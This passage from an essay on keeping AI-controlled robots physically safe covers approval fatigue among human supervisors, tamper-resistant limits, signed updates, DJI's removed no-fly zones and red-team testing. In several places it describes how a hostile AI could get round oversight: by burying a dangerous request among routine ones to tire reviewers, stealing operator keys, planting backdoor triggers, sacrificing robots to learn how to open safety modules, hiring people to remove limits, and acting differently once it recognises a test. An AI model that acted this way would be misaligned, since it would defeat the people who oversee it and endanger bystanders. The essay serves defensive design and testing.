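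Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants are on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles each. The assistants answer requests from the cars and do not watch them continuously. Their workload is hard to judge from this ratio because all seven companies that Senator Markey's office asked refused to say how often their cars need help.

### What the supervisor would miss

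Tired or hurried supervisors also approve things they should refuse. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, gave 113 people without software backgrounds a simulated day of an AI agent's work. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who judged every action separately approved about 40 per cent of these, and an AI reviewer in another group approved about 46 per cent.

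A third group began by writing standing rules. For each type of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something, they chose "allow", "ask" or "never". This cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but the group still let through about 60 per cent of the excess actions. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they usually said yes when asked. The limits on the warehouse robot's domain could fail in the same way, because a limit that relies on asking a person works only if that person refuses the actions it is meant to stop.

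A trained supervisor might do better than the participants, who had nothing of their own at stake. But more than a third of the actions the participants saw were out of bounds, which gave them reason to stay alert. If one request in a hundred were bad, the warehouse supervisor would see about ten bad requests in an eight-hour shift and, at Yan's rate of 40 per cent, would let about four through.

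Fatigue could raise that number. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats attention as limited: a reviewer who gets five requests reads them carefully, while one who is on the three-hundredth is likely to approve a malicious request without reading it properly. These results come from modelling, with no human subjects, but the warehouse supervisor would reach the three-hundredth request after two and a half hours.

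People also turn approvals off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users chose to avoid hundreds of prompts a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

A hostile AI could hide a dangerous request from human reviewers in a long run of dull ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Google DeepMind's work on possible attacks designed to tire reviewers or mislead them with harmless-looking summaries.

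Even a single approval can make a machine less safe. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US transport accident investigator, describes a Waymo car that correctly stopped for a school bus in Austin in January 2026. The car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. There was no crash. Waymo says its cars can reject such advice, but this one followed it. An approval should therefore never loosen a limit in the safety controller, and if the robot's sensors contradict the answer, the robot should stay where it is until a second person has checked.

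The most useful remedy is for the robot to ask for approval less often. According to the Singapore Consensus, Microsoft has argued for asking people to review only high-impact or uncertain actions. If the supervisor approved a whole job at once, such as clearing a pallet, and then only the irreversible acts within it, the share of actions sent for approval might fall to 0.1 per cent, or 12 an hour. Each request could include a picture and a note on whether anyone can undo the act, as *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends for software.

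*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors to test whether supervisors still catch them, and moving people between tasks before they tire. It also advises against giving approval authority to anyone who benefits from the result, which would rule out a warehouse manager with a delivery target.

### Steering from a distance

In remote operation, a person steers the robot instead of only approving its actions. Tesla's remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour, according to Senator Markey's office. Remote operation can free a stuck robot, but it is too slow to correct a bad movement. Waymo gives a typical one-way delay of 250 milliseconds for staff abroad. If the picture and the command each took that long, the warehouse robot's hand, moving at 1.5 m/s, would travel 75 cm before the command arrived, even if the operator reacted instantly. Remote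 staff can therefore choose the robot's next task, but the safety controller has to handle the movement.

### Keeping general AI out of the controller

Since people can check so few decisions, Vermeer and colleagues would also restrict the AI that makes them. They propose banning general intelligence from controlling mobile robots, vehicles and drones. The control software would have to be a narrow AI specialised for navigation and its task, though it could still reroute around an obstacle.

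A general model could help create the narrow one. For the warehouse robot, it might simulate thousands of carton-moving episodes and train a small controller on them. Engineers would test the controller, a named person would authorise it, and a technician would install it by cable. A companion ban would prohibit a general AI from building or downloading a controller without direct human authorisation and supervision.

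A fixed controller with one job is easier to test. The weak point is the authorisation, because nobody can read billions of parameters and see what they will do, so the person who signs relies almost entirely on the tests. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* describes how a robot model can inherit a backdoor, so that a phrase such as "for testing only" suppresses its safety behaviour. A hostile general model could plant such a backdoor deliberately.

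"Narrow" is also getting harder to define. The Physical AI Safety Institute describes the industry's goal as robots that people can put in a new environment and ask, in ordinary language, to do long tasks. Alt and colleagues report that π0.5 works in kitchens that were not in its training data, and credit a training mixture in which 97.6 per cent of the examples came from sources such as other robots and web images. But they cite benchmarks on which models trained on large, diverse robot datasets fail at unfamiliar tasks. A model like π0.5 is not narrow in any ordinary sense, but it falls far short of doing every intellectual task a person can do, so a ban on AGI would not cover it. Vermeer and colleagues concede that companies could meet a ban's strict definition while evading its intent, and that inspections might be hard to scale to so many robots.

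A workable definition of a narrow controller would probably describe what it accepts and does, rather than how intelligent it is. A controller could count as narrow if it accepts only a fixed set of commands, keeps the same parameters until a person authorises a change, and fails when testers ask for anything else. It has to fail because it lacks the ability, since a model that can do the task but refuses could be jailbroken.

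Even a narrow controller gives little protection if it takes orders over a network. "Go to aisle 4", "grip" and "lift" are narrow commands, but a general AI in a data centre can combine them to carry out its own plan, much as GPT-6 Astra did with the simulated household chores. A cap on onboard computing has the same weakness.

Vermeer and colleagues' proposed ban on unauthorised wireless reception would only partly close this gap. A robot that checks the key used to sign a command still cannot tell whether a person chose the command. An AI could get commands through by stealing the operator's key or by making suggestions that the operator simply copies. A robot that obeys speech can also take orders from a loudspeaker. The beacons, permits and padlocks are more dependable here because they restrict the robot regardless of who sends the commands.

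### When stopping makes things worse

Fixed bounds can also prevent a robot from helping. Suppose a home robot is cooking and the oil in the pan catches fire. Covering the pan is not on its task list, and asking a supervisor would take 40 seconds even when the supervisor isn't busy. If the robot stopped and knelt in front of the stove, it would also block anyone trying to reach the pan. Alexander Robey, quoted by GRASP Lab, says shutting down at preset limits was often sufficient in the past because engineers could anticipate most risks. Requiring approval for irreversible acts also assumes that waiting does no lasting harm, which is false in a fire.

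This is a good argument against relying on lists and approvals alone. Builders can add some emergency acts to the list in advance, such as turning off the stove, covering the pan, raising the alarm and moving out of the way, but they can't list acts for emergencies nobody foresaw. A general power to suspend the limits would cover those too, but an AI with that power could free itself at any time by declaring an emergency.

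A heat detector wired to the safety controller could instead unlock the listed emergency actions for two minutes. A hostile AI might start a fire to trip the detector, so the list should contain only actions that do little harm when there is no fire, such as turning off a stove but not breaking down a door.

These restrictions probably have only modest drawbacks in a kitchen. A robot that improvises can make things worse, for instance by throwing water on burning oil, and a valve that closes when the detector trips can shut off the gas without a robot.

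Limits on strength can prevent a robot from rescuing someone in an emergency. Dragging an unconscious 70 kg adult across a floor takes about 275 N if the coefficient of friction is 0.4, and the warehouse robot's two hands can pull with only 200 N. A stronger robot might save that person, but it would also be stronger on ordinary days, when it is more likely to hurt someone. The speed limit near people should also stay in force during a fire, because people run and fall. The geofence should stay too, since the owner can afford to lose the robot.

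The ban on changing its own software survives the objection best, because no kitchen fire requires the robot to install a new controller.

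## Protecting the limits against removal

If a robot is not allowed to change its own software, something must prevent it from doing so, and its limits on force, speed and location need the same protection. Owners often have ordinary reasons to remove a limit, such as wanting the robot to lift more or fly further. A hijacker or a hostile AI could remove the limit in any way that an owner can.

### Five places to keep a limit

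The table ranks limits by the access needed to remove them, starting with the easiest to remove. Firmware is the program inside a device such as a motor drive.

| Where the limit is | What it takes to remove it | Protection | Cost in repair and updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A setting, such as a top speed in a menu | A password or an altered app | Keep the value in the safety controller and log every change | Staff need a supervisor to adjust it |
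| Signed firmware, such as a torque clamp in a motor drive | The maker's signing key, or a flaw in the check | Secure boot and one-time fuses | Only the maker can repair the program |
| The safety controller's own program | Access to the robot, and a key | A physical key switch | Someone has to visit every robot |
| Wiring, such as the lines from the sensors to the safety controller | Tools, and time with the covers off | A sealed module that disables the robot when opened | A broken wire means a new module |
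| The mechanism, such as a gear ratio | Spare parts and a workshop | Build the limit into a part the robot needs in order to move | More force means a new joint, even for a good reason |

Secure boot checks a program before running it. The maker puts the program file through a formula that produces a short number, called a hash. Changing a single character of the file changes the hash. The maker signs the hash with a secret key. Each time the robot starts, a chip recalculates the hash and compares it with the signature, using a public key that can check signatures but not create them. If the two don't match, the program doesn't run.

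The check offers no protection if an attacker can replace the public key. The chip therefore stores a fingerprint of the key in one-time fuses, tiny links that a pulse of current permanently burns out. Additional fuses can record the oldest software version the chip will accept. If the minimum is version seven, the chip won't run versions one to six, so nobody can go back to an older version with a known security hole. This also prevents the owner from returning to version six if version seven makes the robot stumble.

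The best kind of key switch disconnects the wire that carries new code to the safety controller's memory. Some switches only signal their position to the controller's software, which gives weaker protection because faulty or altered software can ignore the signal.

A sealed module might hold the safety controller and the circuit that enables the motors in one block of resin with fine wire running through it. Cutting the wire erases a secret number that the motor drives need to run. This fits the advice of Vermeer and colleagues to use physical security to stop people from sabotaging safety features, adding dangerous equipment or reaching the control systems. But a loose connector that a mechanic could otherwise have fixed in ten minutes would require replacing the whole module, and a hard fall may trigger the erasure.

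The ranking assumes that the attacker starts at a distance. Someone with physical access to the robot may find it easier to reroute a wire than to forge a signature, so a builder has to protect the hardware as well as the software.

### What past break-ins show about independence

According to the Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, hackers put malware known as Triton on the safety controllers of a refinery outside the United States in 2017. The malware caused a fault that made the controllers shut the plant down twice. This account comes from an indictment, which no court has tested. The attack suggests that a separate safety computer is not independent if people can reprogram it over a network. It also shows the value of a controller that stops the machine when the controller itself has a fault.

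The refinery's controllers had key switches to prevent reprogramming, but Dark Reading's *Indictment Against Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm* reports that some were running with the key in the "program" position. ICS-CERT's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2017), a US government analysis of the malware, advises turning the key to that position only when necessary, but notes that many plants change too often to keep it out of that position permanently. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security relays the manufacturer's advice to show operators an alarm whenever a controller is in program mode.

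Robots allow a better remedy because a robot, unlike a refinery, can shut down every time an engineer edits a program. If the key also cut power to the motors while it was in the program position, nobody could operate the robot with the key left there.

ICS-CERT also points out that a disabled safety system causes no harm by itself, because the rest of the plant keeps working normally. The warehouse robot could likewise lose its speed limit in March and hurt nobody until the AI made a mistake in June. A short check at the start of each shift would reveal the loss sooner.

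Also in 2017, the security firm IOActive reported that intruders could use a network to change the safety settings of some collaborative robots, which work next to people. When a force limit is one of these settings, anyone who controls an account that can edit it can raise the limit.

In September 2025, security researchers published a flaw that let outsiders take full control of several Unitree robot dogs and humanoids. An attack using it could spread from one robot to another. Unitree replied that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them to customers as an update. Anyone with full control of a robot's main computer can remove every limit that the computer enforces, so only limits enforced elsewhere could have survived.

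Researchers have studied such attacks less than collisions. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 papers and found that most focused on physical safety.

### Why updates are the hardest case

An update that deletes a robot's speed limit reaches the robot by the same route, and is signed with the same key, as an update that repairs a flaw. Secure boot accepts both because it checks only who signed the software, not what the software does. Blocking all updates would keep out the bad ones but would also leave every flaw in place for the life of the robot.

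An honest sender can still pass on something harmful. In a second case, the Department of Justice alleges that Russian intelligence officers hid malware in legitimate software updates for industrial equipment, and that they infected more than 17,000 devices through this and other methods. Customers who downloaded those updates were following the usual security advice.

Vermeer and colleagues propose that robots take updates only at rest, by wire, at authorised charging stations. They expect three benefits.

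A robot would receive both regular and urgent updates because it has to return to the station to charge. The warehouse robot runs for two hours on a charge, so once the station has an urgent repair, the robot would receive it within about two hours, which is nearly as fast as a wireless update.

The strongest of the three arguments is that no robot would change its program in the middle of a task, because a walking robot that restarts mid-stride falls over.

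Hijackers would also find it harder to get in during an update, depending on where the station gets its files. If the files come over the internet, an attacker can target the station or the maker's server instead of the robot, and an infected update from the maker would reach the robot as easily by cable as wirelessly. A locked charging room in a warehouse still removes many opportunities for attack, but a charger in a private home removes fewer because residents and visitors can reach it.

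It might be better to let the AI receive frequent updates through the charging cable, while the safety controller accepts new code only when a technician turns a key. Suppose a maker has 10,000 robots in use and each update with the key takes a technician five minutes. Updating the whole fleet once would take about 830 hours, so updating the AI this way every week would keep 25 people busy all year. The safety controller's program is short and has one job, so it might need changing only once every two years, which averages about 420 hours a year for the whole fleet.

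Alt and colleagues object that reconfiguring a fleet by hand across warehouses, hospitals and homes limits how fast anyone can respond to a newly discovered danger. One answer is to let remote messages tighten a limit but never loosen it. If the maker found that the robots were misjudging distances, it could cut their walking speed from 1 m/s to 0.35 m/s overnight, and technicians would restore the old speed on site after the repair. A thief who gained the ability to send these messages could halt the fleet, as with a stolen stop key, but could not make any robot faster.

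### How DJI withdrew its no-fly zones

Keeping attackers out of the update channel does not restrain the maker, which holds the signing key. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer drone market, voluntarily began building no-fly zones into its products in 2013. The drone compared its GPS position with a map and would not enter a restricted area. Fortune (2015) reported that DJI would release an expanded version in the United States and Europe as a "mandatory" update.

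From 13 January 2025, another update removed the limit that had kept DJI's drones out of certain areas in the United States. These areas became "Enhanced Warning Zones", where the app alerts the pilot but does not stop the drone. DJI (2025) explained that aviation authorities now publish and enforce their own zones, that drones broadcast identifying information, which helps authorities find offenders, and that the operator bears final responsibility. It had started making the same change in Europe a year earlier.

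According to Benchmark.pl's *Drony DJI z nową funkcją w Europie. Współpraca z EASA*, DJI's map of restricted zones in Europe also did not match the official ones, so DJI's software could block a takeoff where flying was legal. Since January 2026, DJI drones with an EU class mark have used only the official maps.

Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, criticised the removal of the company's no-fly zones in the US. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025) quotes him as writing that there was "substantial evidence" that geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety. According to the article, pilots can switch off the identity broadcast on drones under 250 grams, and a DJI drone of that size had damaged a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles the week before. The no-fly zones were still in force at the time, so their removal can't explain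 the collision.

Later evidence is suggestive but doesn't measure the effect. In 2025 ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems (sUAS) Traffic Analysis*, done with the FAA, the US aviation regulator, tracked drones with sensors near American airports and found flights above the legal ceiling of 400 feet. Commercial UAV News' *The Report That Might Explain the Delay in Part 108* says that DJI made nearly 90 per cent of the drones and that the study flagged the end of DJI's geofencing as a major safety risk. The flights above 400 feet are weak evidence of the effect, because DJI's announcement concerned zones on a map and not the ceiling. Comparing flights into restricted areas before and after January 2025 would give much better evidence.

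The no-fly zones have not come back. Experts quoted in The Watch's *Drones pose increasing risk to airliners near major U.S. airports* want the FAA to consider requiring all manufacturers to include geofencing. The United States has refused to authorise new foreign-made drones since December 2025, and DJI is fighting the decision in court, according to Tom's Hardware's *Independent cyber audit finds zero malware or backdoors in DJI drones*. The ban covers only new models, and Jalopnik's *A Different Kind Of 'Drone Strike'* notes that DJI can still sell its older ones.

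Any update that loosens a limit could require two signatures, one from the maker and one from an outside body such as a regulator. This would protect against a maker acting alone or a thief who steals the maker's key. It might not have kept DJI's no-fly zones in place, because both the FAA and the European regulator might well have signed the update that removed them. The FAA requires only a warning to the pilot, and the European regulator has worked with DJI on the system that replaced the zones.

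### Owners who remove limits

In China, DJI's drones still enforce no-fly zones, and some owners pay to have this limit removed. Police there published ten such cases in May 2026, including one of a Shanghai seller who had altered more than 100 drones, according to Global Times' *China cracks down on illegal drone hacking* (2026). *无人机闯入浦东机场管制空域，“黑飞”背后衍生黑灰产业链* (Yu, 2026) reports that by June the police said he had made more than 400 sales of cracking software. It also describes a man who repeatedly flew an altered drone into the controlled airspace of Shanghai's Pudong airport. In another case, a Shenzhen court sentenced a man to eight months in prison for removing limits from drones and reselling the drones, according to Xinhua's *网警侦破非法破解无人机案件，依法严惩“黑飞”幕后推手* (2026).

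Removing a safety limit can cost very little. ITHome's *盗版 DJI RedFly App 网上叫卖* describes an altered copy of DJI's flight app that sells for 3 to 10 yuan, or less than $1.50. A newspaper reporter tested a drone in a no-fly zone in Fuzhou and found that it would not take off unmodified, but did with the altered app. DJI has warned customers not to download the altered app.

DJI's firmware appears much harder to alter than its app. DJI (2026) says that a security firm spent five months testing two drone models, and that their handheld controllers withstood every attempt to change the firmware. DJI paid for the test, which covered American versions, so it doesn't settle how secure the drones are in China. Even secure firmware doesn't protect a limit that an attacker can defeat through an app. A limit needs protection at every point it depends on, including the source of its position data.

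Some owners have good reasons to want changes. A pilot was right to object when DJI's outdated map blocked a flight from a legal spot. An owner may also need a cheap repair, want to use another supplier's part, or have a robot whose maker has gone out of business. Sealed modules and signed parts, though meant for safety, can give the maker a monopoly on repairs. Farmers have fought tractor makers over similar software locks for years.

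Other changes put bystanders at risk. Global Times describes a group in Sichuan that altered the load settings of more than 30 large farm drones. The owner gains from a heavier load, but the altered drones could drop heavy objects or crash into power lines, and much of that risk falls on people who never agreed to it.

A reasonable rule would let owners repair and modify everything except the safety module and the parts that limit force. They could install a different AI, change the gripper and replace the battery. Any certified supplier could make a replacement safety module, and manufacturers could deposit their signing keys with a third party so that repairs could continue if a manufacturer went bankrupt.

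Researchers and hobbyists may still want a robot with no limits. Some phones burn a fuse when the owner installs unofficial software, which leaves a permanent mark. A robot could do the same when a person unlocks it with a key, and a warehouse could then turn away any robot with a burnt fuse. The owner could still experiment with the robot away from other people's staff.

### A machine with hands

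A key switch keeps software out because software can't turn a key, but a humanoid robot with fingers can. Alt and colleagues warn that robots with this kind of physical access may remove their own guardrails, and argue that it would make safety mechanisms on the robot much more difficult to harden. In the extreme, they write, robots could build and maintain other robots, including copies of themselves. They present this as a risk, not as something robots have already done.

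Whether a robot can remove a safety limit depends a good deal on what it can reach. The warehouse robot's paddle grippers can't hold a screwdriver, and a builder could put its safety module in the middle of its back, out of its reach. A humanoid with fingers might not be able to reach its own back either, but a second humanoid standing behind it could. A limit therefore has to withstand tampering by the robot it restricts and by any others nearby.

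Tamper detection works equally well against robots and people. If opening the module erases the secret number, the motors stop no matter who opened it. But an AI in control of 1,000 robots could sacrifice ten of them while learning to open the module without breaking the wire, and still have 990. Giving each module its own secret would stop the AI from copying one module's secret to the others, but the AI could still use what it learned to open them. People should also notice if ten modules stop working at one site in a week, provided that someone other than the AI is counting.

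Builders can put part of the enforcement where the robot cannot tamper with it. A charger could require a signed reply from the safety module before supplying current, so a robot that had lost its module would run out of power within two hours unless it found another source. This check limits how long the robot can act but does not keep it on the site. Fences and locked doors can do that, as long as no robot has the tools to open them.

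The most durable protection is a part that the robot can't remove without losing the function the part limits. If a slip clutch is the only connection between the motor and the forearm, the motor can't move the forearm without it. Someone could still raise the force limit by tightening the clutch. A small motor with a fixed gear ratio is better, because raising its limit requires someone to supply a stronger motor or a different gearbox.

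Alt and colleagues are right that a capable pair of hands can defeat covers, keys and wires given enough time. Their argument is weaker for limits in the motors and gears, at least while people control the spare parts. It would become much stronger if robots took over robot repair, because a repair robot would have tools, training and parts within reach. A maker could keep people in charge of fitting motors and safety modules and let robots do the rest, though this would take some extra human labour. It could also avoid stocking a repair site with motors stronger than the robots there are supposed to have.

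The Shanghai seller helped his customers one-to-one over the internet to install the software, and other sellers altered drones for strangers. A hostile AI with money could probably hire the same kind of help for a robot, so it might not need a robot's hands to remove the limits. Prison sentences may deter some of the people it tries to hire, but sealed modules and weak motors would still matter when someone agrees to help.

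## Testing whether the limits hold

A safety controller that nobody can open or reprogram may still fail when needed. A relay can stick, or an AI can find a movement that the controller's rules don't cover. Engineers have long been able to estimate how often relays stick, but to learn whether an AI could find a gap in the rules, testers have to look for one first.

### Performance levels

ISO 13849-1, the international standard for safety-related control systems on machines, grades each safety function by how often it may fail dangerously. A dangerous failure leaves the machine running without its protection, for example when the stop circuit can no longer cut the torque. A fault that stops the robot needlessly doesn't count as a dangerous failure.

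| Level | Dangerous failures per million hours | Failures a year among 1,000 robots running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10 to 100 | 88 to 880 |
| b | 3 to 10 | 26 to 88 |
| c | 1 to 3 | 9 to 26 |
| d | 0.1 to 1 | 1 to 9 |
| e | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.1 to 1 |

Level d, which Agility's controller reaches, therefore means between one failure in ten million hours and one in a million.

Engineers calculate these figures from data on the parts. A relay maker, for example, switches a batch of relays on and off until 10 per cent have failed dangerously. Suppose that takes a million operations, and the warehouse robot uses its relay to stop 100 times a day, or 36,500 times a year. The average time to a dangerous failure is then 1,000,000 / (0.1 × 36,500), or about 274 years. At 1,000 stops a day it falls to about 27 years, so frequent false alarms wear out the relay sooner.

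Redundancy and self-checks improve on the parts. Suppose one complete channel of the robot's safety controller fails dangerously once in 50 years on average, or 2.3 times per million hours. That channel alone would reach level c. With two channels, the robot loses its protection only if both fail, and a self-check that catches the first fault stops the robot before the second can occur. If the checks catch 90 per cent of dangerous faults, each channel has about a 4 per cent chance of developing a hidden fault over the 20-year life that the standard assumes. Averaged over those years, the chance that it has one at any given moment is 2 per cent. Either channel can fail first, so the rate of double failures is

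2 × 0.02 × 2.3 = 0.09 per million hours

Some events, such as overheating, disable both channels together. If 2 per cent of failures are of this kind, they add 0.05 per million hours, bringing the total to 0.14, which is within level d. Without the self-checks, the total would be about six times as high.

Sharif (2026), in *Rethinking robotic safety*, argues that an array of cheaper sensors of different kinds can replace expensive certified ones if engineers validate the safety function as a whole. His company, 3Laws, sells safety software, but the arithmetic supports his argument as long as the sensors don't share a weakness. Dust, for example, can block both a camera and a laser scanner.

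### Three million hours without a failure

A maker might prefer to skip the calculation and simply run the robots. If a safety function fails at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing no failure in N hours is e^(−λN). The highest rate that would still produce a clean trial 5 per cent of the time is the 95 per cent upper bound:

e^(−λN) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 3/N

To show that a safety function fails less than once per million hours, a maker needs 3 million hours of operation without a failure, equivalent to 1,000 robots running day and night for 125 days. One failure during the trial raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. Someone also has to trigger the safety function regularly during the trial to reveal hidden failures.

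Software updates make the problem worse, because the hours from before any change that could affect the safety function no longer count. A maker that made such a change every week would never have more than 168,000 hours from its 1,000 robots. The upper bound would never fall below 18 failures per million hours, which is level a.

The calculation and the trial both assume that faults, such as a sticking relay, occur at random and not because someone would benefit from them. If the safety controller accepts new speed limits from the AI's computer, a hostile AI could raise the limit on all 1,000 robots on the first day, even if every part is excellent and the calculated rate is still 0.14 per million hours.

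Adding layers has a similar weakness. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, none of which is a perfect barrier. If three layers each miss one accident in ten, and their misses are independent, one accident in a thousand gets through. A hostile AI would look for the cases that all three miss, so multiplying the three rates doesn't give its chance of success.

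### Handing the robot to an attacker

The test that fits this problem is to replace the AI with a program that tries to break the limits, then check whether the layers beneath it still hold. For the warehouse robot, the test could go as follows.

1. Write each limit as a number that an outside instrument can measure, such as the speed of the hands near an object, the boundary of aisle 12, or the time from a stop order to the loss of torque. Cameras on the walls should take the measurements, because the attacking program could falsify the robot's own.
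2. Install the attacking program on the AI's computer. Give it every password, manual and network connection that a future AI might obtain.
3. Start with crude attacks, such as maximum commands to every joint or random commands.
4. Move on to attackers that learn. A search program can try thousands of command sequences in simulation, keep those that come closest to breaking a limit, and vary them. Security specialists and a strong general AI model should each have a turn.
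5. Repeat the best attacks on a real robot behind a fence, with force gauges where people would stand. Add ordinary trouble, such as a 15 kg load, a covered sensor or a jammed radio.
6. Run everything again after each repair.

A search program would probably find some gaps quickly. For example, if the safety controller measures hand speed relative to the robot's torso, it leaves out the speed that walking adds. If the AI swung an arm forward while walking, the controller would allow a separation of 1.45 m when the safe minimum is 1.75 m.

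The AI could also let go of a 15 kg carton in mid-swing. The carton would carry about 17 joules of kinetic energy, ten times what the chest absorbs at the contact limit, even if the robot stayed within its speed limits. A test that checks only for broken limits would miss this, so the force gauges should count every impact, including those from thrown objects.

A robot should pass the test of its physical limits only if it never violates them. A low average violation rate is not enough, because an attacker who finds one sequence that breaks a limit can repeat it on every robot. The safety controller's program and settings should be identical before and after the test. The stop should also work within its stated time and distance while the attacking program is running, and again with the AI's computer switched off.

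If attackers find no way past the robot's limits, the test shows only that those attackers failed in the time they had. Testers should report how long the attackers tried and what access they had. Testers can also plant ten known gaps in a copy of the controller and count how many the attackers find. If the attackers find only six, they have probably missed some gaps in the real controller too.

### Tests that flatter the robot

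The easiest mistake is to test a safety filter with perfect sensing. A simulator has the exact position of every object, and a filter that uses those positions will do better than one that relies on a dusty camera. If real sensors can overestimate a distance by 10 cm, the test has to include that error. If sensor data passes through the AI's computer, the test should let the attacker change that data.

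Another mistake is to pause the simulator while the AI thinks. *RT-Safe* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent vision-language models, including GPT-6 Astra, by having them guide a simulated robot along 36 city routes among pedestrians and vehicles. In the busiest streets, collisions rose from 3.3 per run when the simulator paused for the model to 40.7 when it kept running. About 84 per cent of the real-time collisions happened while the model was still deciding what to do. Setting the models to reason for longer raised the total to 62.

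The models received different instructions in the two conditions, which may explain part of that increase. In many of the collisions, something ran into a robot that was waiting for its next command, which is less alarming than a robot running into people. Still, the ranking of the models changed between the two conditions, so a buyer who relied on the paused test could choose the wrong model.

Testers can also miss hazards if they check only how a task ends. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that puts an apple on a stained plate and then wipes the plate. The final scene looks fine, though the apple has touched the dirt. The benchmark therefore checks each safety condition before or after the step that creates the risk.

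### Scores for the AI itself

*IS-Bench* tests the AI model rather than the layers beneath it. It covers 161 simulated household scenarios with 388 risks, such as a stove left on after cooking. *SafeRelBench* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method on newer models and focuses on risks from how objects are arranged, such as a robot moving something that is holding up another object. In both benchmarks, as in *RT-Safe*, the models often finished the task unsafely.

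| Benchmark | Model | Tasks completed | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| *IS-Bench*, with a general reminder about safety | GPT-4o | 81.3% | 33.8% |
| *IS-Bench*, with a general reminder about safety | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8% | 42.5% |
| *SafeRelBench*, with risks from object arrangement | GPT-5.4 | 73% | 40% |
| *RT-Safe*, busiest streets, simulator paused | Average of eight | 91.3% | 19.8% |
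| *RT-Safe*, busiest streets, real time | Average of eight | 94.1% | 0.7% |

The models tested in *IS-Bench* mostly failed to notice the risks. When Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the exact safety conditions, the share of tasks it completed safely doubled from 33.8 to 67.5 per cent. When they asked it to list the hazards itself, that share did not change, and it completed fewer tasks overall.

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark and used AI models to write rules for robots in ordinary language. Six months later, *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presented a second version, based partly on US hospital injury reports that the team turned into 319 written scenarios and 287 short videos. The best models named the likely injury in about 92 per cent of the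 written scenarios. They were much worse at applying a robot's own limits to a picture. In one example, a model is told that each of its arms can lift 10 kg and must point to the objects it can safely pick up. Across 164 such images, the models broke the stated constraint between 38.6 and 75 per cent of the time.

The video results show why a model like Gemini 2.5 Pro can't replace a safety controller. Its estimate of the last moment a robot could prevent the injury was off by 0.75 seconds on average. In that time the warehouse robot's hand travels more than a metre.

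*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced a third version, ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether a model refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when it is unsure. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google's new planning model for robots outperforms other leading models on two safety benchmarks and halts a humanoid when a person is nearby. These are the developer's own results. In the model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind tells users not to rely on its robotics models for safety-critical work, such as in healthcare or transport.

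*LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024), a study publicised by King's College London, tested language models for discrimination in tasks such as rescue and home assistance, and for whether they would accept dangerous or unlawful requests. Every model approved at least one seriously harmful command. Improve the News, a news digest, reports that the models approved taking away a disabled person's wheelchair and brandishing a knife at workers. The first version of the paper dates from June 2024, so newer models may do better. Failing a model for a single approval is a strict standard, but it suits a robot that strangers can talk to, since they can keep asking.

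### What a good score is worth

A benchmark score describes one model, so it can't support the claim that a limit holds whatever AI controls the robot, but it can help estimate how often the robot will need its limits. Suppose a hidden fault disables the speed limit at a random moment in an eight-hour shift, and staff check the limit at the start of the next shift, on average four hours later. An AI that commands a dangerous speed an average of once every 1,000 hours has about a 0.4 per cent chance of doing so before the check. For an AI that does so an average of once an hour, the chance is nearly 90 per cent. A better AI therefore makes accidents rarer even with the same safety controller.

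Existing benchmarks are too small to establish rates that low. If a model passed all 161 scenarios in *IS-Bench*, its failure rate in similar situations could still be as high as 1.9 per cent under the 3/N rule. If one in a hundred of the warehouse robot's 600 actions an hour involved such a hazard, the robot could fail about once every nine hours.

Benchmarks and supervised trials may be the only evidence available on harms that geometric checks can't detect, such as a robot handing a knife to a toddler. In that case, the maker should make weaker safety claims or keep knives out of the robot's reach.

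Scores may also mislead if models behave differently when they recognise a test. Alt and colleagues expect robot models to do this, because language models already show signs of recognising tests and simulated rooms look artificial. They therefore want tests on real robots, though they concede that these are expensive and that nobody can ethically stage many of the dangerous situations. This is a prediction from founders of a laboratory that plans to do such testing, and they report no measurements of the effect in robots.

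The test with an attacking program is less vulnerable to this problem because it doesn't depend on the AI behaving well. But if the attacker is itself a general AI model, it might find a gap and not report it. Simple search programs and human specialists should therefore attack the same robot independently.

### The safety case and a change of AI

A safety case is a written argument that a machine is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. It breaks that claim into smaller ones and gives the evidence and assumptions for each. A performance level or benchmark score can be evidence for one of these smaller claims. Part of the case for the warehouse robot might look like this.

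| Claim | Evidence | After a change of AI |
|---|---|---|
| The hands cannot exceed 1.5 m/s relative to the body | Motor and gearbox data, measured top speed | Still valid if the body is unchanged |
| Torque is off within 2 seconds of a stop order | Component calculations, tests with an attacker | Calculations still valid; repeat the attacks |
| The robot kneels without falling | Trials with and without a load | Repeat if the balance program has changed |
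| The supervisor gets about 12 requests an hour | Site records | Measure again |
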